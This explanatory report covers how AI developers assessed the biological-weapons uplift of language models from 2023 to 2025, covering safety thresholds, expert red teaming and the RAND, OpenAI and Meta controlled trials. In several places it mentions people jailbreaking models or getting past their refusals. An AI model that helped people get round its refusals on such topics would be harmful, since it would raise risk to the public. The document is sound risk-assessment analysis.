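# How AI developers' judgments of biological uplift changed from 2023 to 2025

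## Biological uplift and the thresholds developers set for it

In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers of large language models reported that their models gave people little or no measurable help towards biological weapons beyond what was already on the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections it had previously held in reserve, and in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies called the step precautionary and said they had not shown that their model crossed the threshold that requires such protections.

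How much of this change came from stronger models and how much from a different standard of proof depends first on what the companies were measuring and where they set their thresholds.

### Uplift as a comparison

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Those other tools are the baseline, and a figure for uplift means little without it. A model that provides dangerous facts adds little if people could quickly find the same facts with a search engine. OpenAI therefore randomly assigned participants to two groups in the trial reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half used the internet and what they already knew, and the other half also had GPT-4.

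Suppose, with invented figures, that science graduates take a written planning test marked out of 100. They average 30 points with the 2023 web, 35 with today's web, 50 with last year's model and 60 with the newest model. The newest model's uplift is then 30 points over the 2023 web, 25 over today's web and 10 over last year's model. Only the baseline differs between these figures. A developer who wants to know what one release adds will use the 10-point figure, while someone asking how much risk language models have added since 2023 will use the 30-point figure. Ratios can also mislead, since a rise from 4 points to 10 is a two-and-a-half-fold uplift but still leaves everyone far from completing the task.

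Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against a baseline of what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". In a footnote, Anthropic said the purpose was to see how much risk the current generations of models are creating, and conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. The difficulty is that volunteers tested in 2025 cannot be restricted to the internet as it was in 2023.

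### Whose work, and towards what

A single figure for uplift also omits whom the model helps. In this field, a novice is someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist experience. Helping novices make a known agent increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Helping experts make the same agent mostly saves them time, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) ranked it lower, partly because experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. Help with making a novel agent is a separate concern because vaccines and other defences against it may be weak or nonexistent.

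OpenAI's GPT-4 trial tested access to information on known biological threats and did not cover novel ones, because OpenAI judged that models at the time were mainly good at synthesizing existing text. A negative result for students and known agents can therefore leave open whether a model would help other users or help with novel agents.

For the same trial, OpenAI divided the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attempt must succeed at all five. If a person had an even chance at each stage (invented figures again, with the stages independent of one another), the overall chance of success would be about 3 per cent. A model that raised the chance at one stage to 90 per cent would bring the total to just under 6 per cent, while one that did so at every stage would bring it to 59 per cent. A large gain on one written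 task can therefore change the danger only slightly, unless most attempts fail at that step. Such steps seem to exist. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), drawing on talks with biosecurity specialists, described the processes as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure" and often subject to one or more bottlenecks. Some of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing. OpenAI noted that its tasks, all of them on paper, did not test whether anyone could physically make anything.

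### How developers test for it

Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. A system card usually covers some red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities or for weaknesses in its safeguards. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI observed that most skilled red teamers cannot judge whether a biological answer is harmful, while most biologists have little practice at exploiting a model's weak points. It therefore paired red teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests.

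An ordinary chatbot refuses many questions about pathogens, so testing it would partly measure its refusals. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The experts in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had access to one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made this practice a rule, because an attacker might persuade a model to drop its refusals, or steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove the refusals.

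The tests differ in what a result can prove. A rule-out test checks for knowledge that a dangerous assistant would need, such as the answers to specialist multiple-choice questions. A developer can clear a model that does badly, but a high score does not settle whether the model is dangerous, because this knowledge is only one of several things it would need. A rule-in test is harder and closer to the real task. In one such test, novices attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help. Developers take a high score on a rule-in test to show that the model has crossed a threshold.

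Rule-out tests are quick and cheap to run, so they come first. Anthropic (2023) planned to start with a simple multiple-choice test and to test more thoroughly only the models that did well on it. If a model scores too high for rule-out tests to clear it, and nobody has yet run a convincing rule-in test, its developer can't show whether it is safe or dangerous.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

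The first version of the policy took effect in September 2023 and committed Anthropic to matching its safeguards to its models' abilities through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", whether by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". Catastrophic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic measured the increase against the risk already posed by search engines and textbooks. It deliberately excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, so that nobody could use one dangerous model on the market to justify another.

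Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure its weights so that any attacker less capable than a state was unlikely to steal them. It could not deploy the model until world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the security was not ready, Anthropic had to stop training.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the threshold so that a model would cross it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. A model that crosses the threshold needs the ASL-3 deployment standard, which protects against misuse, and the ASL-3 security standard, which protects against theft.

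Anthropic kept that wording in 2025 and gave it the name CBRN-3. In March it added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. (The whole scheme changed again with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), after the judgments at issue here.)

The 2024 rewriting made the threshold harder to reach in one respect. A model that helped only trained virologists, or that gave them a new method of attack, could have qualified under the 2023 text but would not under the 2024 text. CBRN-4 requires much more: that a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could come close to a world-class state programme. The change of baseline, however, made the threshold easier to reach. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed that a model might drop back to ASL-2 if dangerous information became more widely available. A baseline fixed at 2023 removes that possibility,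 and the gap between it and the newest model grows with every advance.

The policy also contains two versions of the threshold that do not quite match. In the summary table, the threshold is help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix's detailed definition, help with obtaining, producing or deploying one is enough. Read literally, the appendix sets a much lower bar, since a model could meet it by helping with only one of these steps. The mismatch remained after both 2025 revisions. When Anthropic explained the protections for Opus 4, it used one version in the main text and the other in a footnote.

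Neither version gives a number for "significantly". Anthropic keeps a list of specific capabilities that would call for stronger measures, but it treats the list as sensitive and plans to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly where the threshold lies.

Anthropic's 2025 revisions left the biological threshold unchanged but loosened some related commitments. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025 because it considered it an unnecessary complication. On 14 May, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. It now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, because it judged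 that the threats behind CBRN-3 did not warrant protection against them. A less demanding standard is easier for a company to adopt as a precaution, though the remaining requirements were still considerable.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its beta framework in December 2023, rating each of several risks as Low, Medium, High or Critical. On the CBRN scale, Low meant information of "comparable utility to existing resources", and Medium meant meaningful help to experts with a known threat. A model reached High if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, which is much less training than the science degree in Anthropic's example. A model that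 gave meaningful help to science graduates but not to first-year students could in principle meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The criteria for Critical included enabling anyone at all to create a known threat.

OpenAI described the sort of result that would support a Low rating, in which neither biologists with doctorates nor undergraduates did better on a written task with GPT and a search engine than with the search engine alone. It left the percentages blank. It also did not say how much improvement would raise a model to Medium or High, although its scale for cyberattacks gave a figure, a saving of more than half the time on key tasks. OpenAI called the levels speculative.

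OpenAI was to rate each model twice, before and after applying safeguards. If the first rating was High, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model, and could deploy the model only if the second rating was Medium or below. Restricting the model to trusted users could count as a safeguard.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* defined the harm in question as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, where the beta had "many individuals", and kept the alternative of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a summary two months later, OpenAI described a High model in biology as one that could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training", enough for them to make a biological or chemical threat. This repeats the novice half of the old definition nearly word for word but omits the other half,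 about experts and novel threats. The summary is a single sentence and may be incomplete, but if OpenAI has dropped the expert half, the threshold became harder to reach for a model that mainly helps specialists. The threshold for novices did not clearly move in either direction.

Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI will not release it until the company is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology, this means safeguards that prevent users from gaining expert capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* renamed the old scorecard the Capabilities Report and added a Safeguards Report. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after publicly acknowledging this and while keeping its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Anthropic's policy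 has contained a similar clause since 2024. These clauses affect the safeguards and not the thresholds, but they are in some tension with Anthropic's refusal in 2023 to let other companies' models lower its standard. Google DeepMind and xAI also have their own frameworks.

### The burden of proof

The policy revision that matters most for Opus 4 came in October 2024 and changed what Anthropic has to prove. Under the first policy, a model triggered ASL-3 by doing too well on tests that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic would run the tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and aimed for them to trigger ASL-3 with a sixfold margin below the level of real concern. If a model did too well on a test and closer study showed that the test was too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests and resume training.

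In 2024 Anthropic dropped both the fixed tests and the sixfold margin, admitting that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It now had to make the case that each model needing full testing was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, Anthropic wrote, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". When it released Opus 4, Anthropic restated the rule that stronger standards are required when models reach thresholds or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them".

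This changes the consequence of a high score on a rule-out test. The score still does not show that the model is dangerous, but it removes the developer's evidence that the model is safe, and under the 2024 rule that loss can be enough to bring in ASL-3. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote, describing a possibly "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

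The older policy's tests had a margin of caution built in, so it was not simply the laxer one. But it required action only after a warning sign, while the newer policy requires safeguards unless there is reassurance that they are unnecessary. The newer policy also leaves more to judgment, because the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case for a model is good enough.

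In its beta framework, OpenAI used forecasts to deal with uncertainty. Its duties began when a model reached High or when OpenAI expected it to. By June 2025, OpenAI was writing that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and could not definitively predict real-world misuse. It said it intended to prepare anyway, given the stakes.

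## Expert red teaming of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

When OpenAI and Anthropic first examined their models for biological risk, neither had a capability threshold to compare them with, and nobody had run a controlled trial. The companies relied on red teaming by specialists. OpenAI used the results mainly to describe what GPT-4 could do at the time. Anthropic also used its results to make an alarming forecast of what later models would do.

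### What OpenAI's experts found

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, starting in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4. Their fields included law, education, chemistry, nuclear risk and biorisk. In the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruitment probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

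Some of these experts tested whether GPT-4 could provide the information needed for nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The red teamers had access to early versions of the model, including one that had minimal safety training and was close to a helpful-only model. OpenAI reported on the four kinds of weapon together, so it is unclear whether some of its findings apply to biological weapons.

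GPT-4 could give general accounts of past weapons programmes and useful criticism of a user's plans for obtaining materials. It could also rework some biochemical compounds already described online and identify mutations that alter a pathogen's ability to cause disease. OpenAI thought such information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, who would have less background than the novices described in later thresholds.

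The experts found considerable weaknesses in GPT-4. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that could sabotage or delay an attempt. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong. These faults tended to appear when the experts asked for multi-step instructions, which a beginner would presumably need most. Wrong answers also often looked persuasive, which is a bigger problem for someone who can't check them.

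The experts also put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key danger was the model's ability to quickly produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. This was an early, informal measurement of uplift. But the experts had chosen the questions themselves, and OpenAI published neither the number of questions nor the times. Ten months later, OpenAI reported a randomized trial in which it found no evidence that GPT-4 saved people time.

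OpenAI judged overall that access to GPT-4 was "an insufficient condition for proliferation" but could change what information was available to people seeking such weapons, who would still need equipment and materials that are often hard to get. The experts did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose. OpenAI released GPT-4 with refusal training and monitoring, and warned that jailbreaks could still get past its safeguards.

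### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) described a project that dealt only with biology. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours, or roughly four working weeks for one person, with leading biosecurity experts. The experts learned to jailbreak the model and worked through a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public product.

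They first defined which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how often the model would have to be right. Reliability matters because an attacker often needs many correct pieces of information in succession. Suppose someone needs 20 correct answers and the errors are independent. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get all 20 right in about 12 per cent of attempts, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time would do so in about 82 per cent. A model that gives an occasional expert-level answer is therefore far from dependable, but a fairly small gain in reliability can make it much more useful to an attacker.

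Anthropic found that its model sometimes gave accurate and detailed answers at an expert level. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas it studied, but not all, and it saw signs that larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who already had internet access, and could enable some tasks the attacker couldn't otherwise do. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risks could become real within two to three years.

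The day before Anthropic published this account, its chief executive gave the same warning to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei said that some steps towards a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. He said models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a substantial risk that models could fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers put appropriate safeguards in place. Reuters reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm (*US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, 2023).

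Amodei called his forecast a straightforward extrapolation. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give a roughly six- to twentyfold annual increase in what goes into a model, but nobody had shown how much uplift in biology a given increase would produce. Anthropic kept its detailed results private because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check that part of the argument.

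Anthropic released Claude 2 in the same month. The company considered the present effects small and had already changed its training and added filters to reduce harmful answers, so the release was not an outright contradiction. Two months later, it gave Claude 2 the baseline ASL-2 rating. That rating covered only Claude 2, and the company expected much more dangerous models within three years.

### The forecast and the events of 2025

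Anthropic's July 2023 forecast of two to three years was close to when developers felt obliged to act. The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 two months before it began, and OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High just as it was beginning.

It is harder to say whether the models had become as capable as Amodei feared. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months before Opus 4, and tested it in a small controlled study of weapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without one, but even the best plan by a participant using the model had critical mistakes that would have caused the plan to fail in the real world. The experts who red teamed the model reached mixed conclusions. So this model, released 19 months after Amodei's testimony, could help with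 more of the work but could not fill in all the missing pieces.

The decisions of 2025 don't show whether Amodei's forecast was right either, because both companies acted as a precaution. The absence of an attack wouldn't refute the forecast, since it concerned models without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also made both the forecast and the later judgment about Opus 4, so the two aren't independent. A company that expects danger by a certain date may need less evidence to conclude that the danger has arrived. OpenAI's similar decision is some evidence that Anthropic was not merely confirming its own expectations, though the two companies had shared many concerns since 2023.

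### What red teaming can establish

A virologist who asks a model a difficult question and recognizes the answer as correct has shown that the model can supply that information. Even one such answer may be a good reason to train the model to refuse such questions. Failing to get a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model can't supply it, because a more persistent tester might have succeeded.

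Neither result measures uplift, because nobody has attempted the same task with only the internet. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so their sessions may overstate how much a novice would get from the model. But experts may also underrate a plain explanation of something they learned years ago, which could be what a novice needs.

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots might teach better than search engines because they can combine many sources, adapt their explanations to the reader, and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), by Sandbrink, cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. One suggested reason its biological weapons programme failed is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, missed a basic distinction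 about the agent he was working with. A search engine is little help to someone who doesn't know there is anything to look up. Still, Sandbrink considered it an open question whether the models of the time taught such subjects better than search engines.

OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to its own work. When it reported its randomized trial, it counted the GPT-4 system card and Anthropic's statements among the evidence that models could share information relevant to biological threats, but said it was still unclear whether models improved on the internet. Anthropic had recognized this gap in 2023, when it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run and to repeat on future models. Its claim that a model could speed up an attacker who already had the internet was therefore the considered opinion of people who had seen the model's answers, and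 no measured comparison supported it.

### The MIT classroom exercise

Some outside evidence came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The groups used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and several other models. According to the paper, the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists produce such viruses, and directed the groups to published protocols. Two groups got past occasional refusals, and the third met none.

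Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They accepted that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, but attributed this mostly to how little the public knows about which pathogens could cause one. They called for outside testing of models before release, removal of dangerous publications from training data, and screening of all DNA orders.

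The exercise cannot support so strong a conclusion. Soice and colleagues described it as qualitative, without pre-registration or detailed records, and based their paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group had only the internet, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The students had no time to have a chatbot take them through a protocol, but Soice and colleagues thought there was little need because the published instructions were already so detailed. If that is right, much of what the students found was available without a chatbot.

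In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on open-weight models and bioterrorism, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the biological citations in a policy paper about releasing such models. 1a3orn argued that, apart from statements by AI companies, the only evidence was one very questionable experiment without a control group. The essay proposes that anyone claiming these models would aid bioterrorism should show that people could not easily get the information elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops them. 1a3orn also asked whether Anthropic's experts had spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet, but Anthropic had not published enough to answer the question.

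Some biosecurity researchers accepted part of this criticism. SecureBio, which counted two of the MIT paper's authors as members, had produced a follow-up study on open-weight models, again without an internet-only group. A co-author who posts as "a g" agreed that a Google-search control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee said they would welcome such a control, but pointed out that researchers in this field often hold back their most persuasive evidence because publishing it could be dangerous. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret evidence should be especially rigorous in what they do publish.

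Other commenters objected that the worry had always been about future models. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats GPT-4's weakness as proof that later models would be safe. A control group in 2023 could not have shown what the models of 2025 would do, but it would have given the forecasts a measured starting point, and repeating the comparison with each new model would have shown whether uplift was growing.

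In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made a similar criticism of the SecureBio study and five studies of other kinds of misuse. They considered the studies insufficient on their own to show that open models added to existing risks, but did not call them wrong. By then, two studies, one from the research institute RAND and one from OpenAI, had included an internet-only group. Kapoor and colleagues cited both, and neither had found that language models significantly increased people's access to the information needed for a biological attack.

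## The controlled trials of 2023 and 2024 that found no significant uplift

Unlike the early red teaming, the trials that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024 and Meta published that July had a comparison group. All three organisations reported that giving people a language model as well as the internet made no statistically significant difference to how well they planned a biological attack or answered questions about one.

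Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A trial can find no significant difference because the model gives no help, or because too few people took part for the help to stand out from the ordinary differences between them.

### RAND's team exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 15 teams of three researchers played attackers. For the main comparison, RAND wrote four scenarios, whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and randomly assigned 12 of the teams so that each scenario had three. One team in each scenario had only the internet, the second also had a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and the third had the internet and another chatbot, LLM B. RAND did not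 name the chatbots, but both were available to the public in summer 2023.

RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, a person with experience in biology, and a person with experience with language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a detailed plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. They did no laboratory work.

Four experts in biology and four in security judged how feasible the plans were, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. Scores of 9 and 4, for example, give 6 rather than the 6.5 of an ordinary average. The judges first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and scored the plans again.

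The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points and the teams with a chatbot 3.30. If chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B slightly worse. The judges did not consider any of the plans good enough to carry out.

Refusals may explain part of this result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team said it had got the information it needed from LLM B but later received the lowest score of the 12, so users' impressions of how much a model helped are evidently a poor guide to uplift.

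Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team could also shift the result. One of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and scored 2.99, the lowest of the group. Without that team, the internet-only average would have been 0.18 points higher, at 3.70 (author's arithmetic). That change is nearly as large as the difference RAND reported.

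RAND gave the remaining three teams a chatbot and one of the same scenarios. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, so they were the teams most like the novices in developers' thresholds. They scored 1.25 and 2.12, while the internet-only team on that scenario scored 3.57. But RAND had no similar team working without a chatbot, so it could not tell whether the chatbots had helped.

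The third extra team was skilled at getting past models' refusals. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but RAND attributed this to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the chatbot. The score is also not quite comparable with the others, because only four judges assessed the plan and they did not discuss it as a group. The other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average after the group discussion.

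Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models of summer 2023, but some of their remarks support only a weaker claim. They acknowledged that the participants might have been unable to imitate real attackers, or that the design of the exercise might have held every team back. Either problem could have produced the same result even if the models were dangerous. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

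### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams, and its sample was much larger. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional experience in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological materials). It also recruited 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology, whom it called students. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

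The experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, which OpenAI called research-only, at a secure site under supervision. OpenAI considered this version too sensitive to give to the students, who used standard GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to work around its refusals. By one automated count, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'.

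Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Each task covered a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants did all five in random order, in a single session of up to five hours. The typical participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

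A virologist from Gryphon scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant covering all the key steps, and completeness meant giving the details needed to carry them out, including tacit knowledge. A second expert then checked the scores. The graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants to rate its difficulty.

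Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI saw no clear trend in innovation, time or difficulty. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy to the level of experts who had only the internet.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. But OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. The footnote is unclear about whether this applied to the experts, the students or both groups together.

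OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it treated as a cause for greater concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with one of the 25 without. That difference could easily be luck, because if five high scorers were split at random between two equal groups, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic).

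Even if the gains were real, they might not all reflect better understanding. OpenAI suggested that the gain in completeness might come partly from how people recorded their answers. A model writes long, detailed text, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

Other features of the trial could have hidden an effect. Participants were free to ignore GPT-4, and a few did. The model could not browse the web or use data-analysis tools. A participant who missed an early step also received no accuracy points for later ones. This rule makes practical sense because a failed early step would stop a real attempt, but Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who got everything right except an early step would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

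The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse requests, so the difference does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than novices. The students were the group closest to the novices in OpenAI's threshold for High capability, yet they used the model with refusals. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. It declined to draw strong conclusions about the abilities of undergraduates in general.

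### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported a trial by Meta that covered biological and chemical attacks. Each team of two spent six hours writing a plan that ran from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or military-style operations.

The control teams had internet access. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. These additions removed one of the main limitations of OpenAI's trial. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of each plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. As in RAND's exercise, they used a structured process to reconcile their judgments, and Meta then combined the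 scores.

Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either of the two model sizes, or for either kind of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. The decision mattered more than usual because Meta could not take back the model's weights after publishing them.

Outsiders can learn little from this result. Meta said that a preliminary study had shown its sample was large enough, but it reported neither the number of participants nor the size of any difference. Its account is consistent with either a small gain or a small loss. Secrecy about weapons is unlikely to explain the missing number of participants, since that number would not help an attacker and Meta reported in the same paper that 62 volunteers took part in its cyberattack trial. Meta also did not say whether the teams used a version of Llama 3 that did not refuse requests.

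### How large an effect the trials could detect

Researchers usually want a trial to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. That chance depends on the number of participants, how much their scores vary and how strict the statistical test is. Researchers usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average.

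The calculation below is the author's arithmetic, not OpenAI's. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that a trial will detect 80 per cent of the time is approximately

(*z* + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, where *z* depends on how strict the test is and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent chance of detection. OpenAI had 25 people in each group, so the square root is 0.283. It used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement. At the usual 5 per cent level *z* is 1.64, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.7 standard deviations. The average participant with GPT-4 would have to outscore about three-quarters of the people without it.

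OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which made the test much stricter by dividing the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. Without a correction, 25 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 72 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. OpenAI did not state how many tests it corrected for, but five measures on five tasks make 25 for each group of participants. Dividing by 25 lowers the level to 0.2 per cent, which raises *z* to 2.88 and the smallest detectable effect to about 1.05 standard deviations. For an effect of that size, the average participant with GPT-4 would have to outscore about 85 per cent of those without it.

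These figures are hard to convert into points without knowing how widely the scores varied. If we assume a standard deviation of 2 points on a task, the trial could reliably detect gains of at least 1.4 points without the correction and 2.1 with it. OpenAI's largest average gain was 0.88 points. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample size allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected".

RAND's exercise was even less sensitive. Mouton and colleagues said they could have detected a difference of about 1 point on their 9-point scale. Judging by their published scores, that is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (author's arithmetic).

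RAND's result is also compatible with a fairly wide range of true effects. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published scores, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. This is some reason to doubt that the chatbots raised scores by 2 points, but a gain of half a point remains possible.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He said the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one happens to succeed. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have answered it, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, the result would have been significant. Marcus thought the mistake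 was probably inadvertent but led OpenAI to understate the risk.

He was right that the correction was a poor fit for the main question. It treats a gain in accuracy on each task as a separate discovery, but small gains on several tasks may all be signs of the same effect. Adding the task scores together makes such an effect easier to detect.

The footnote does not settle whether Marcus is right. OpenAI measured five outcomes and found no sign of improvement in three of them. Singling out accuracy after seeing the results is more likely to turn up an effect by chance than choosing it beforehand, and OpenAI did not say that it had chosen total accuracy in advance. Marcus called for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

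He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 25 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent, as coin tosses are.

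OpenAI's results therefore suggest, but do not establish, that the research-only model gave experts some help with written tasks. OpenAI similarly wrote that access to this model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and suggested that its larger sample and the lack of refusals might explain why RAND had seen no sign of uplift.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

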